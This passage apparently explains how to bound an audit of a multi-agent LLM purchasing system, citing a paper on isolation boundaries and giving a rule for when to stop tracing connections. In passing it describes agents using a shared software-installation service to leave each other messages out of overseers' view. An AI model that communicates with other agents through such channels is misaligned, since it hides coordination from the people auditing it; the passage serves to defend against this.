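The purchasing agent is connected to the supplier, which is connected to a bank, a warehouse and other customers. An auditor can't follow every connection and needs some way to decide when to stop.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five boundaries where failures can begin: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, a decision and its execution, one agent and another, and the system and its surroundings. An auditor can use these as a checklist.

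A workable rule is to follow each connection outward from the behavior under audit, and to stop only where two conditions hold:

- The records include everything that passes through the connection.
- Replacing what lies beyond it with another realistic option makes little difference to how often the behavior happens.

The supplier's website meets both conditions. The scaffold records every order and reply, and the company could switch to another supplier without much effect on unreviewed spending. The approving agent fails the second condition because an approver that received the original request could stop the spending. The scaffold's code for checking orders one by one also fails the second condition.

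OpenAI's service for installing software also fails the second condition, even though it looked like an ordinary utility. If it had kept each agent's activity separate, agents would have found it much harder to leave each other messages. An audit should treat any place where agents can both read and write as a possible way for them to communicate.

The rule determines how far an auditor should look, but not everything within that range has to be part of the mechanism. The £500 rule, for example, belongs in the audit because changing it could change the outcome, even if philosophers disagree about whether it is part of the mechanism or a standing condition.

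Sometimes an auditor will have to stop before the audit is complete. If the approving agent belonged to an outside firm that refused to share its records, the auditor could still examine the purchasing agent. But the auditor should report that nobody has checked how the approvals work, and shouldn't call the whole system safe.
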